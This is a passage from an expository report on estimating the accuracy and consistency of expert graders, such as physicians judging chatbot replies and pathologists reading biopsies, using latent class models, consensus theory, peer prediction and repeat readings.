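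With three graders, accuracy can also be solved for directly. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) derives formulas simple enough for a hand calculator, though the working paper prints them with small errors that are corrected below. The formulas use the covariance of each pair of graders, which is how much more often both flag a reply than they would if their flags were unrelated. Ito flagged 26 percent of replies and Lopez 36 percent, so if their flags were unrelated, both would flag the same reply 9.36 percent of the time. Both flagged 16.4 percent of replies, so their covariance is 0.0704. The covariance is 0.0576 for Ito and Shah and 0.0396 for Lopez and Shah.

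A similar quantity for all three graders together is 0.0190. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the three covariances gives V = 1.5, and the share of unsafe replies is

ρ = ½ ± √(¼ − 1/(4 + V²)) = 0.5 ± 0.3

which is either 20 or 80 percent. At 20 percent, Ito's rates are

C = 0.0704 × 0.0576 / 0.0396 = 0.1024

hit rate = 0.26 + √C × √(0.8/0.2) = 0.90

false-alarm rate = 0.26 − √C × √(0.2/0.8) = 0.10

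The same steps give Lopez a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 25 percent, and give Shah a hit rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. A grader gets a high estimated accuracy when their flags tend to match those of the other two graders, relative to how much those two agree with each other.

The 80 percent solution fits the labels equally well. Under this solution, most replies are unsafe, and all three graders tend to pass unsafe replies and flag safe ones. To rule it out, the analyst has to assume that the graders are better than chance.

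Pullin and colleagues point out that EM often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which is implausible for a human judge. They prefer a Bayesian version, which starts by weakly assuming that judges are right about 60 percent of the time and revises that assumption using the labels. An extension pools information across judges, which moves the estimate for a judge who has labeled only a few cases closer to the group's average.

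### When judges share mistakes

Physicians who trained on the same outdated guideline will make the same mistakes. A confident, fluent reply with the wrong dose may fool every grader. Conditional independence fails in such cases, and the model then counts agreement on a mistake as evidence of accuracy.

The estimates from the table above could be far from the true rates if the graders reacted only to how alarming a reply sounded, not to whether it was unsafe. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 replies sounded alarming, and 140 of those were unsafe, along with 60 of the calm-sounding replies. If Ito flags 90 percent of alarming-sounding replies and 10 percent of calm ones, and Lopez and Shah also react to tone at their estimated rates, the labels and the estimates will be the same as before. But Ito will have caught only 126 of the 140 alarming unsafe replies and 6 of the 60 calm ones, so Ito's true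 hit rate is 66 percent rather than 90, and the true false-alarm rate is 16 percent rather than 10.

Spencer, building on a 1988 result by John Uebersax, explains why the estimates understate the judges' error rates. A latent class model sorts cases into whichever classes best explain the judges' agreement, here the alarming and the calm. If the judges respond only to those classes, and no judge does worse than chance at detecting them, both estimated error rates are at or below the true ones. Any mismatch between the classes and the truth adds mistakes that the model cannot detect.

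Pepe and Janes could measure the resulting error because they had data from a study that gave 666 people three hearing tests and included a gold standard for hearing impairment. All figures are percentages.

| | False positives: model | False positives: actual | Missed cases: model | Missed cases: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 13 | 40 | 16 | 34 |
| Test 2 | 13 | 36 | 24 | 38 |
| Test 3 | 31 | 54 | 10 | 25 |

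The model also estimated that 54 percent of people had impaired hearing, when the true share was 42 percent. Its estimates suggested diagnosing an impairment when at least two tests were positive. This rule wrongly labeled 42 percent of people with normal hearing as impaired and missed 30 percent of those with an impairment. Nothing in the labels showed that the model was wrong, because with three judges it uses all seven observed numbers to estimate its seven unknowns. That leaves no data to test whether the judges' errors are independent.

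People can share a motive for giving a wrong answer, not just a blind spot. Spencer cites a survey in which Frauke Kreuter, Ting Yan and Roger Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three questions about failing grades. A latent class model estimated that only 1 or 2 percent of those who had received a D or an F denied it when asked about specific or worst grades. According to the registrar's records, about 25 percent did. Someone who hides a bad grade in one answer will probably hide it in the next, so the consistent answers look truthful.

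More judges let the analyst check the model, but the usual checks are unreliable. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four diagnostic tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of accuracy, prevalence, sample size and degree of overlap. The standard model typically overestimated the hit rates of the two overlapping tests by about 9 percentage points, and in some datasets by 40. Its 95 percent intervals for those hit rates contained the true value only about 18 percent of the time. With 5,000 patients per dataset, that figure fell to 5 percent, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the biased estimate.

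Okkaoglu and colleagues then looked at the graphs that analysts use to find which tests share errors. The graphs identified the correct pair 12 percent of the time and wrongly identified the other two tests 65 percent of the time. In one typical setting, sharing errors raised the correct pair's agreement from 82 to 87 percent. The model accounted for the extra agreement by overestimating that pair's accuracy, which led it to underestimate the accuracy of the other two tests. It predicted that those two would agree on 79 percent of patients, when they actually agreed on 82 percent, so the graph wrongly suggested that they shared errors. The graphs did work in some settings where the other two tests were much more accurate than the pair that shared errors.

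Analysts who know which judges share errors can build the overlap into the model. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) found that this reduced the bias considerably in simulations based on real studies, though not always to zero. In a setting based on childhood tuberculosis with 2,000 patients, the corrected model still overestimated one test's hit rate by 7 to 13 percentage points. Analysts who don't know where the overlap is can include a term for every pair and have the model shrink the unimportant terms. That worked reasonably well when the tests shared errors only among sick patients, but when they also shared errors among healthy patients, 22 percent of the models failed to converge.

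In AI oversight, most of the useful information about shared errors therefore comes from outside the labels. A developer knows which graders trained together, which used the same reference site, and which AI judges come from the same model family. Before collecting any labels, it makes sense to choose graders who are likely to make different mistakes, because the estimates are so hard to correct afterward.

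### When there is no single answer

Latent class models also assume that every case has one true answer, and they will produce one even when none exists. Suppose seven physicians grade 1,000 replies and agree about 900 of them. The other 100 replies lay out options for the patient without recommending one, and five of the physicians always fail such replies while the other two always pass them. The model will treat the majority's grade as correct, so each of the two dissenters will appear to have made 100 errors. Giving "inaccurate" graders less weight would then remove a legitimate disagreement from the data.

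An ambiguous question can cause the same problem. Spencer asks what the right verdict is when a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution failed to prove it. The answer is "guilty" on the facts but "not guilty" under the rules of evidence. A model of judges and juries would give an estimated error rate, but it would be unclear which verdict counted as correct. For this reason, Pepe and Janes object to estimating a test's accuracy for a disease that has no clinical definition.

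Anthropologists faced this difficulty when they interviewed people about their own culture and did not know the right answers themselves. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder proposed cultural consensus theory, a method for estimating how much each person knows and testing whether the group has a shared set of answers.

In the version for yes-or-no questions, person i knows the group's answer with probability Dᵢ and otherwise tosses a coin. Two people always match if both know the answer. If at least one of them is guessing, they match half the time. The share of questions on which they match, M, is therefore

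M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/2, so 2M − 1 = DᵢDⱼ

If the three pairs among three people agree on 86, 77 and 74 percent of questions, the products of the pairs' competences are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The only positive solution is individual competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. This calculation resembles the one for Ito, Lopez and Shah, and it also assumes that people make their mistakes independently.

To test whether people share one answer key, researchers make a table of these products for every pair of people. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the table a single pattern can account for. If everyone draws on the same key, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the second, and a common rule of thumb is at least three times as large. No one's estimated competence should be negative, since that would mean the person systematically contradicts the key. Romney, Weller and Batchelder applied the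 method to disease classifications by women in Guatemala. The women's answers about which diseases were contagious fitted a single key, but their answers about which diseases called for "hot" or "cold" remedies did not.

The rule of thumb is too lenient for grading AI output, where most cases are uncontroversial. If two equally large camps of equally competent graders use different answer keys that agree on a share a of the cases, the first eigenvalue is a/(1 − a) times the second. Camps whose keys differ on 10 percent of replies therefore give a ratio of 9 and easily pass as a single culture. A developer should run the test separately on each criterion, or on each kind of reply where standards seem likely to differ. Running it only on the replies where graders disagreed would not work, because that selection distorts the matching rates.

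Royce Anders and Batchelder extended the theory to several answer keys in *Cultural Consensus Theory for Multiple Consensus Truths* (2012). Their model sorts people into groups, estimates a separate key for each group and measures each person's competence against their own group's key. With enough graders and enough contested replies, it could place the two dissenting physicians in a small group with its own key and still identify a careless member of either group.

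Finding a group of graders who share an answer key does not show that the key is right. Graders who all learned the wrong maximum dose would share a consistent key, and so would graders with a principled view of patient choice. Someone still has to read the items on which the keys differ. But comparing two answer keys is easier than examining thousands of separate disagreements, and a dispute about a dose has a factual answer that a pharmacist can look up.

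### Asking experts what their colleagues will say

All these methods can fail when the majority is wrong and a few people know better. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) proposed also asking each person to predict how others will answer. Their method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The best-known example of a "surprisingly popular" answer comes from asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer.

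For example, 70 percent of physicians might pass a chatbot's reply and predict, on average, that 90 percent of their colleagues will pass it. The other 30 percent might flag it because they know of a rare drug interaction, and predict that 75 percent will pass it. The average prediction for "pass" would be 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 75, or 85.5 percent. Only 70 percent actually pass the reply, so "flag" would be the surprisingly popular answer.

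The method relies on people being unsure whether the reply is safe. Unsafe replies draw more flags than safe ones, and people's predictions are a mixture of what they would expect in each case. If the reply really is unsafe, the average prediction will therefore understate the number of flags. This assumes that people start from the same background beliefs, reason well about what their own evidence implies for other people's answers, and are numerous enough for the averages to be stable.

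Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and skin lesions. In the medical test, dermatologists judged whether lesions in 80 photographs were benign or malignant, and the researchers compared the results with the known diagnoses. Across all the experiments combined, the method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. Only a minority of the questions were about lesions, so the combined figure is weak evidence about how much the method would help a panel of physicians.

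The method also needs a question with a true answer. If physicians disagree about whether a chatbot should give firm instructions, one side will still be more popular than they predicted, but that shows only that they underestimated its support. Their predictions may be more useful here than the answer the method selects. A physician who flags a reply and correctly predicts that most colleagues will pass it knows her view is unusual and can probably explain it. One who flags the reply and expects everyone else to do the same may have misread it or may not know that her standard is unusual, so the developer has a reason to ask her.

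Peer prediction uses similar information to pay people for honest answers when nobody can check them. In the original version, by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser (2005), the organizer uses each person's report to predict a colleague's, and pays the person more when the prediction is accurate. Anyone who expects the others to report honestly then earns the most, on average, by doing the same. But the graders could also be paid well if they all passed everything.

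Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013) addressed this by paying two graders for agreeing on the same item and deducting how often their answers to different items agree. Ito and Lopez gave the same label to 70.8 percent of the replies. Ito's label for one randomly chosen reply matches Lopez's label for a different one 56.7 percent of the time. Their score is the difference, 14.1 points. Two graders who pass every reply would score zero, because their labels would match 100 percent of the time in both comparisons.

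Such payments discourage laziness but not shared shortcuts. If two graders both flag the longer half of the replies without reading them, they agree on every reply and on half of the random pairs. This earns them 50 points, more than three times as much as Ito and Lopez. An expert whose defensible standard differs from her colleagues' may also lose money by applying it honestly. Developers who care about legitimate disagreement should hesitate to tie pay to agreement in any form.

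### Recent uses with AI labels

Developers and researchers now apply these methods to labels that AI systems produce. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) used two language models to sort 35,278 code comments by how programmers had used AI. The models disagreed about the type of task in a third of the comments and about the type of help the AI had given in 43 percent. The researchers used the Dawid-Skene model to combine the labels.

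With only two judges and one population, the labels alone give the statistical model too little information, and more categories make the shortage worse. Al Mujahid and colleagues therefore added 400 comments that two human annotators had already labeled, and a starting assumption that the labeling models were usually right. They then compared the combined labels with the human labels on another 100 comments. Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1 (which corrects for chance; 1 is perfect), was 0.70 for type of task and 0.81 for type of help. Before discussing their differences, the two annotators had agreed with each other at 0.76 and 0.66, respectively. This was an outside check on the models' labels, but the standard was the judgment the annotators settled on, which was not independently verified.

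The check was also too small to test the rarer categories. In the human-labeled sample, about 5 percent of the comments with a clear task concerned improving existing code, and 6.5 percent concerned bug fixes. In the full dataset, the shares were 16 percent and 1.5 percent. The human-labeled comments were a random sample from the same collection, balanced by programming language, so the shares should have been roughly similar. Al Mujahid and colleagues interpret the differences as facts about programmers, but more likely the language models draw the line between categories differently from the humans. The 100 test comments included only about five examples of each category, so this would hardly have affected the overall agreement score.

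Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, is more cautious about pathologists' labels. The study uses NuCLS, a collection of breast cancer images in which pathologists marked cell nuclei. Its creators used a procedure like Dawid and Skene's to infer a reference answer from those marks. Olayinka does not treat that answer as biological truth, and instead asks how often an AI system would agree with another qualified pathologist.

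Olayinka compared the AI system's decisions at 1,144 points in the images with the marks of five pathologists, who had worked once without an algorithm's suggestions and once with them. The AI system, which did not make those suggestions, agreed with the pathologists 54.7 percent of the time in both conditions. But estimates of its agreement with a future pathologist ranged from about 41 to 65 percent, depending on which slides the analysis included and how much statistical dependence it allowed between the AI and the pathologists. There was no independent answer, such as a molecular test of each nucleus, to show which estimate was closest.

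The difference between the two conditions was much more stable, staying within about one percentage point of zero under nearly all the same changes of assumption, even though individual pathologists' agreement with the system changed in a fifth of the paired cases. Olayinka tested the pattern on 800 simulated datasets that broke the models' assumptions in eight ways. The difference was usually easier to estimate than the level, except when the AI's and pathologists' decisions were more strongly linked in one condition than in the other. In that scenario, the models' intervals for the difference never contained the true value.

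When developers compare two versions of a system against the same graders, a higher agreement score for the newer version may partly reflect errors it shares with the graders. If developers trained that version on the graders' labels, it may have learned their mistakes along with their standards. Developers can measure how much shared errors raise the score only by using cases with independently established answers.

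## Reader studies: many experts, the same cases, and the same expert twice

In a reader study, many experts judge the same cases independently, and researchers compare their answers with one another or with a reference standard. Some researchers bring the experts back months later to judge the same cases again. The repeat readings measure occasion noise, which is the variation in one expert's judgments of the same case at different times. With only one reading per expert, researchers cannot separate this noise from lasting differences between experts.

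### 115 pathologists and 240 breast biopsies

Pathologists classify breast biopsies on a scale of increasing concern. The tissue may be benign, or it may show atypia, meaning abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer. The next category is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which cancerous cells are confined to the milk ducts, followed by invasive cancer. The changes form a continuum, so the boundaries between categories are partly a convention.

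Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, gave slides from 240 biopsies to 115 pathologists in eight US states. Each pathologist read 60 slides, one per biopsy, for a total of 6,900 readings. They had no time limit and no standard definitions. Three internationally known experts supplied the reference standard. They read all 240 slides independently, then settled their differences over four full-day meetings. All figures in the table are percentages.

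| Panel's final diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Pathologists chose something more serious | Pathologists chose something less serious | Panel members' own first readings agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87 | 13 | – | 91 |
| Atypia | 48 | 17 | 35 | 80 |
| DCIS | 84 | 3 | 13 | 97 |
| Invasive cancer | 96 | – | 4 | 97 |
| All cases | 75.3 | 10 | 15 | 90.3 |

Pathologists rarely missed invasive cancer, but they agreed with the panel on atypia less than half the time. Of the 27 pathologists who read one slide that the panel called atypia, 9 called it benign, 13 called it atypia and 5 called it DCIS.

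The three experts initially agreed unanimously on 180 of the 240 cases, or 75 percent. The similarity to the pathologists' 75.3 percent is a coincidence, since it is harder for three people to agree than for one person to match a settled answer. It is fairer to compare the pathologists' figure with the 90.3 percent in the last column, although that figure is also biased in the experts' favor because their first readings helped determine the final answer.

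In 17 cases, the experts had been split at first and their final diagnosis differed from the pathologists' most common one. Elmore and colleagues repeated the analysis using the pathologists' most common diagnosis as the reference in those cases, and again without the 17 cases, and the results hardly changed. The low agreement therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual diagnoses by the panel. But this doesn't establish that the panel was right, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no evidence its classifications predict patients' outcomes better than the pathologists' do. When they call a reading an "overinterpretation", they mean only that it was more serious than the panel's.

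Some of the disagreement with the panel probably reflects differences in skill. Pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week agreed with the panel 72 percent of the time, and those who read at least 20 agreed 80 percent of the time. Pathologists with a primary academic post agreed 81 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those with no academic affiliation. However, the panel members were prominent researchers and teachers, so academic pathologists may instead have learned to use the same boundaries between diagnoses as the panel.

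The pathologists often knew when a reading was doubtful. They wanted a second opinion on about a third of their readings, and agreed with the panel on 63 percent of those, compared with 82 percent of the rest. An AI developer could collect the same information with little effort by asking overseers to mark the grades they would like a colleague to check.

### How the mix of cases changes the rate

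Many pathologists disliked the study, and several explained why to Titus (2015) for the trade magazine *CAP Today*. Jean Simpson, a breast pathologist, objected that nobody practices this way, because pathologists show difficult cases to colleagues. Shi Wei, another pathologist, added that pathologists also order extra stains, and that the study's mix of cases was unrealistic. Atypia made up 30 percent of the test cases but makes up only 4 to 10 percent of breast biopsies. Elmore and colleagues had included the extra cases to measure agreement on atypia more precisely.

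A later calculation, adjusted to the mix of biopsies among American women in their fifties, estimated that the panel would confirm 92.3 percent of diagnoses. But the adjustment made diagnoses of atypia look less reliable, with only about 38 percent confirmed. Pathologists had read about 10 percent of the benign slides as atypia, and benign biopsies are so common in practice that these readings outnumber the correct diagnoses of atypia.

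A companion study of skin biopsies shows how much the mix can change the overall rate. Joann Elmore, who led both studies, had once received three readings of her own skin biopsy, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) had 187 pathologists read 48 slides each and sorted their diagnoses into five classes. A panel of three specialists again provided the reference standard. The figures are percentages.

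| Class | Pathologists agreed with panel | Share of test cases | Share of cases in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 92 | 10 | 83.1 |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 25 | 15 | 8.3 |
| III: severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 40 | 25 | 4.5 |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 43 | 24 | 2.2 |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 72 | 25 | 1.9 |

Pathologists agreed with the panel in 52 percent of all their readings. Weighting each class's agreement rate by its share of cases in practice gives about 83 percent. The second figure is higher because easy cases are more common in practice than in the study, not because the pathologists are more skilled.

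The same thing happens with data for AI systems. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a set of 24,000 tweets with a reported 92 percent agreement among annotators about hate speech. A majority of annotators found hate speech in only 5 percent of the tweets, and all of them found it in only 1.3 percent. Most of the agreement was on tweets that nobody would have flagged. A developer who reports agreement should therefore report it separately for each kind of case and say how they chose the cases.

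Measured agreement also depends on the number of experts. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) covers 792 consecutive lesions that doctors at eight German hospitals suspected of being melanoma. Eight expert pathologists sorted them into invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, moles and everything else. All eight agreed on only 53.5 percent of the lesions, but at least five agreed on 90.9 percent. Unanimity among eight people is a demanding standard. If each gave the usual answer 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all eight would give it only 66 percent of the time. Even so, the experts agreed unanimously on just 10 of the 73 non-invasive melanomas, which suggests that this category is difficult to diagnose.

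### Reading the same slide twice

Kenneth Bloom, a pathologist then at GE Healthcare, made a deeper objection to the breast study. He told Titus that differences over borderline slides are "not really disagreements". He said pathologists learn from mentors in different schools of thought, which have their own philosophies of patient care. Bloom also argued that the name of a lesion hardly matters if the woman will have the same operation either way.

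If Bloom is right, much of the discordance is legitimate disagreement. But a pathologist who applies a settled philosophy should usually give the same slide the same diagnosis a year later. Forty-nine pathologists in the breast project read their 60 slides again after at least nine months. They repeated their own diagnosis 92 percent of the time for invasive cancer and 84 percent for both DCIS and benign tissue, but only 53 percent for atypia. Two different pathologists agreed on atypia 43 percent of the time, only 10 points below the rate at which pathologists agreed with themselves.

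The skin study had a similar result. The 118 pathologists who reread slides after at least eight months weren't told they had seen the slides before. They chose the same class 67 percent of the time, while two different pathologists agreed 55 percent of the time. For moderately abnormal moles, pathologists agreed with themselves only 35 percent of the time.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

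Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide the noise in a group's judgments into three parts. Level noise is the difference between judges' averages, as when one physician gives higher danger scores than another overall. Pattern noise is the part that depends on the combination of judge and case, as when a physician is strict about medication but relaxed about rashes. The rest is occasion noise, the variation within one judge. When the parts are measured as variances, they add up:

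total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Suppose two physicians score two chatbot replies for danger, from 0 to 10, and do so again a month later:

| | Reply about chest pain | Reply about a rash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician | 5, then 7 | 3, then 5 | 5 |
| Second physician | 6, then 8 | 8, then 10 | 8 |

The physicians' averages are each 1.5 points from the overall average of 6.5, so the level noise has a variance of 1.5², or 2.25. The first physician scores the chest pain reply one point above her own average and the rash reply one point below, while the second does the reverse, so the pattern noise has a variance of 1. Each score is one point from the average of that physician's two scores for that reply, which gives the occasion noise a variance of 1. The total is 4.25, which equals the average squared distance between each score and the mean score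 for its reply.

If the physicians had scored each reply only once, the developer could still have estimated level noise but could not have separated pattern noise from occasion noise. Scores affected by a physician's bad morning would have looked like a considered view about rashes.

Level noise is easy to see in the German melanoma study because all eight experts read the same lesions. One expert diagnosed non-invasive melanoma in 4.7 percent of them and another in 18.6 percent. The most experienced expert diagnosed non-invasive melanoma least often and invasive melanoma most often. Haggenmüller and colleagues had that expert decide the 72 cases in which no diagnosis had a majority, and the expert diagnosed 37 of them as invasive melanoma. The reference standard for the hardest cases therefore partly reflects one person's threshold.

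A whole panel may also use a different threshold from the one used in ordinary practice. In the American skin study, pathologists gave 2,247 readings of slides that the panel had placed in the middle class. They chose a less serious class 1,215 times and a more serious one only 124 times. If they had just been careless, their readings should have scattered more evenly in both directions. More likely, the panel needed less evidence than most pathologists do to call a mole severely abnormal. The slides alone are not enough to determine whose threshold is better for patients.

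### How much disagreement can come from firm views

Repeat readings put a limit on how much discordance can come from experts with firm, opposing views. Suppose overseer A would flag a particular reply with probability a each time she graded it afresh, and overseer B would flag it with probability b. The chance that they disagree is

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

The chance that A gives two different answers on two occasions is 2a(1 − a), and the chance for B is 2b(1 − b). The average of the two is

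a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)

Subtracting this average self-disagreement from the disagreement between A and B leaves (a − b)². If A flags the reply 90 percent of the time and B flags it 20 percent of the time, they disagree with each other 74 percent of the time and with themselves an average of 25 percent of the time. The difference is 49 percentage points, which matches (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49.

This quantity is never negative, and it reaches 1 only when one overseer always flags the reply and the other never does. Averaged over many replies and pairs of overseers, it is therefore the largest possible share of comparisons in which two people have fixed and opposite views. Dividing it by the total disagreement gives a ceiling:

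share of disagreements that can come from fixed, opposing views ≤ (disagreement between experts − self-disagreement) / disagreement between experts

With more than two possible answers, the difference between the two disagreement rates is half the sum of the squared gaps between the experts' probabilities of giving each answer, and the same ceiling applies. In the skin study, experts disagreed with one another 45 percent of the time and with themselves 33 percent of the time. Fixed, opposing views can therefore account for at most 12 of the 45 percentage points, or 27 percent of the disagreements.

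| | Same pathologist agreed twice | Two pathologists agreed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast: benign without atypia | 84% | 77% | 30% |
| Breast: atypia | 53% | 43% | 18% |
| Breast: DCIS | 84% | 79% | 24% |
| Breast: invasive cancer | 92% | 89% | 27% |
| Skin: moderately abnormal mole | 35% | 25% | 13% |
| Skin: thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% | 31% |
| Skin: all classes | 67% | 55% | 27% |

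These ceilings are imprecise. For atypia, the 95 percent confidence interval for self-agreement runs from 47 to 59 percent, which alone means the ceiling could be anywhere from 7 to 28 percent. If pathologists remembered some slides, their self-agreement would be inflated and the true ceiling would be lower. A long gap between readings can make the ceiling too low, because a pathologist who adopted a new standard in that time would count as inconsistent despite having had a firm view at each reading.

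The results still count against the strong version of Bloom's argument, because most disagreements about atypia do not come from two pathologists who would each give the same answer every time. The results are consistent with a weaker version, in which schools of thought make pathologists more likely to choose one diagnosis but don't fix their answer. A pathologist with a stable threshold might still change her answer on borderline slides, because her impression of the slide varies a little from day to day.

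### Separating usual answers from slips

Tilts of this kind matter when most people's answers are a little unstable. Suppose one overseer would flag a reply 70 percent of the time and another would flag it 30 percent of the time. They would disagree 58 percent of the time, and the ceiling on fixed, opposing views would be 28 percent. But they lean in opposite directions, which a developer might reasonably want to know.

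Gordon and colleagues therefore define a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if they labeled the same item repeatedly. Their method, the disagreement deconvolution, estimates how often people depart from their primary labels, then removes the effect of those slips from the data. The estimate can use repeated labels, which many datasets already contain because organizers ask some questions twice to check that annotators are paying attention. Without repeats, the method estimates the slip rate from regularities in the table of annotators' labels, which requires stronger assumptions.

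A simplified version shows why the correction can work in either direction. Suppose there are two possible labels and everyone departs from their primary label 10 percent of the time. People then disagree with themselves 18 percent of the time. If two annotators disagree on 30 percent of items, their primary labels differ on

(0.30 − 0.18) / (1 − 2 × 0.18) = 19 percent of items

That is less than the 30 percent observed, because some disagreements were slips. But it is more than the 12-point difference between the two rates, because slips can also lead two people with opposite views to give the same answer.

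Gordon and colleagues applied the method to online comments that people had labeled as toxic or not. Researchers usually combine such labels by majority vote and score a classifier against the result, often using the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. By that measure, classifiers for toxic comments scored as high as 0.95. But an imaginary classifier that always gave the majority label scored only 0.73 when its answers were compared with each annotator's estimated primary label. For object recognition, where people nearly always agree about what is in a photograph, the correction made little difference.

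The score of 0.73 means that many people would consistently object to the majority's decisions, whether or not their objections are sound. A primary label is a person's usual answer, and the method counts it as their opinion even if they have misunderstood the question every time.

An AI developer can run a similar test by mixing outputs that overseers have already graded into later batches, without marking them as repeats. If overseers matched their earlier grades about 80 percent of the time, 200 repeats would measure that rate with a margin of error of roughly 5.5 percentage points. The developer would need to do this before overseers discuss their grades, since Gordon and colleagues warn that methods for resolving disagreement can hide people's original views. The HealthBench physicians' grades include no repeats, so nobody can apply the test to them.

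### Training and fixed cutoffs

How much experts disagree with themselves depends partly on how clearly the task defines the answer. Before doctors treat some lung cancers with the drug pembrolizumab, a pathologist estimates from a stained slide what percentage of the tumor's cells carry a protein called PD-L1. The treatment options change at 1 percent and 50 percent. The rules fix both cutoffs, so a pathologist who would prefer one of 40 percent has no legitimate reason to apply it.

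*Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) reports on 751 pathologists who took one- or two-day courses in scoring these slides. After training, they agreed with three experts' consensus on 95.6 percent of readings at the 1 percent cutoff and 87.3 percent at the 50 percent cutoff. Those on the two-day course also reread 15 cases a day later, and their two readings agreed 95.9 percent of the time at the 1 percent cutoff and 91.4 percent at the 50 percent cutoff.

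These rates are high, especially since many cases were close to a cutoff. But participants may have remembered a slide after only one day, even with a new case number on it. They also took no test before the training, so the study cannot show how much the courses helped. In an earlier study that Bänfer and colleagues cite, an hour of training made no significant difference to ten pathologists' scores. Bänfer and several colleagues work for the company that ran the courses, and Merck, which sells pembrolizumab, sponsored the courses.

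Even with a fixed cutoff, pathologists can also disagree about what is on the slide. The experts gave one tumor a score of 60 percent, but the pathologists' average was 44.6 percent, and nearly half of them put it below the 50 percent cutoff. The tumor has a true percentage of stained cells, so the two groups cannot both be right. Bänfer and colleagues counted the lower scores as wrong. With trained pathologists so evenly split, counting the cells would be a better way to determine which scores were right.

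Changing a rule can raise agreement without training. In 2018, new guidelines for staging thin melanomas dropped the number of dividing cells, which pathologists have trouble counting reliably, and relied more on the tumor's depth. Elmore, Elder and colleagues (2018), in *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, reclassified the readings from their skin study under the new rules. For the thinnest invasive melanomas, agreement between pathologists rose from 41 to 51 percent, and self-agreement rose from 59 to 64 percent. Greater self-consistency therefore accounts for about half of the ten-point gain, although the comparison is rough because the new rules also changed which tumors counted as thin. A rule that excludes useful information can still make pathologists more consistent, and Elmore and colleagues caution that better agreement need not mean better accuracy.

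Written definitions don't always help, either. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which annotators who received a definition of hate speech agreed barely more often than those who didn't. A definition with a number in it leaves less to interpretation than one that relies on people recognizing hatred or an atypical cell.

In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024) asked thirteen breast pathologists from the United Kingdom and Ireland whether ten biopsies showed atypia. A local group had already failed to agree on these cases. The thirteen pathologists' overall agreement was 64.1 percent, with a kappa of 0.22. In the UK, their answers would decide whether a woman returned to routine screening or had another procedure followed by five years of annual mammograms.

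The experts sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. Cells in healthy tissue tend to line up in one direction, and some experts took the loss of this alignment as evidence of atypia while others took it as evidence against. After two meetings, agreement rose to 77.2 percent. On one biopsy, the vote went from 10 to 3 in favor of atypia to 6 to 3 against. Four of the original thirteen did not vote the second time, but even if all four had previously voted for atypia, at least three others must have changed their minds, so many of the original judgments on that biopsy were evidently not firm.

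The fixed cutoffs are not the only likely reason for the difference between this study and the PD-L1 study. The British and Irish cases were exceptionally hard, the experts had no training beforehand, and the two studies measured agreement differently. If every pathologist matched a reference answer 87.3 percent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, any two of them would agree about 78 percent of the time. That estimate is the one to compare with 64.1 percent, and it is close to the agreement the thirteen experts reached after their meetings.

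### Stable mistakes

Repeat readings can identify judgments that an expert does not hold firmly, but they cannot show that a firm judgment is right. A physician who learned the wrong maximum dose of a drug will approve the same dangerous reply every time she sees it, and she would do well if a developer chose overseers for their self-consistency.

Even a careful expert can be inconsistent. A pathologist may change her diagnosis when she rereads a slide because it lies almost exactly on the boundary between two categories. Forcing her to be consistent would make her seem more certain without adding any information. It would be more useful to record that the case is borderline, and to collect several independent readings if the AI system needs a single label.

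A reader study can sometimes show that an error is very likely. In 11 of the German cases, all eight experts independently gave the same diagnosis, which differed from that of the hospital's own pathologist. Even then, the hospital's pathologist may have seen further slides or stains, and eight experts can share a mistake. El Sheikh and colleagues did not try to determine which of the thirteen British and Irish experts were right. The women's later results could not settle it either. All ten had benign follow-up biopsies and a normal mammogram, but atypia is a sign of higher risk in future years, so a woman can have it and remain healthy.

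## Second opinions, peer review and the legal test of a defensible judgment

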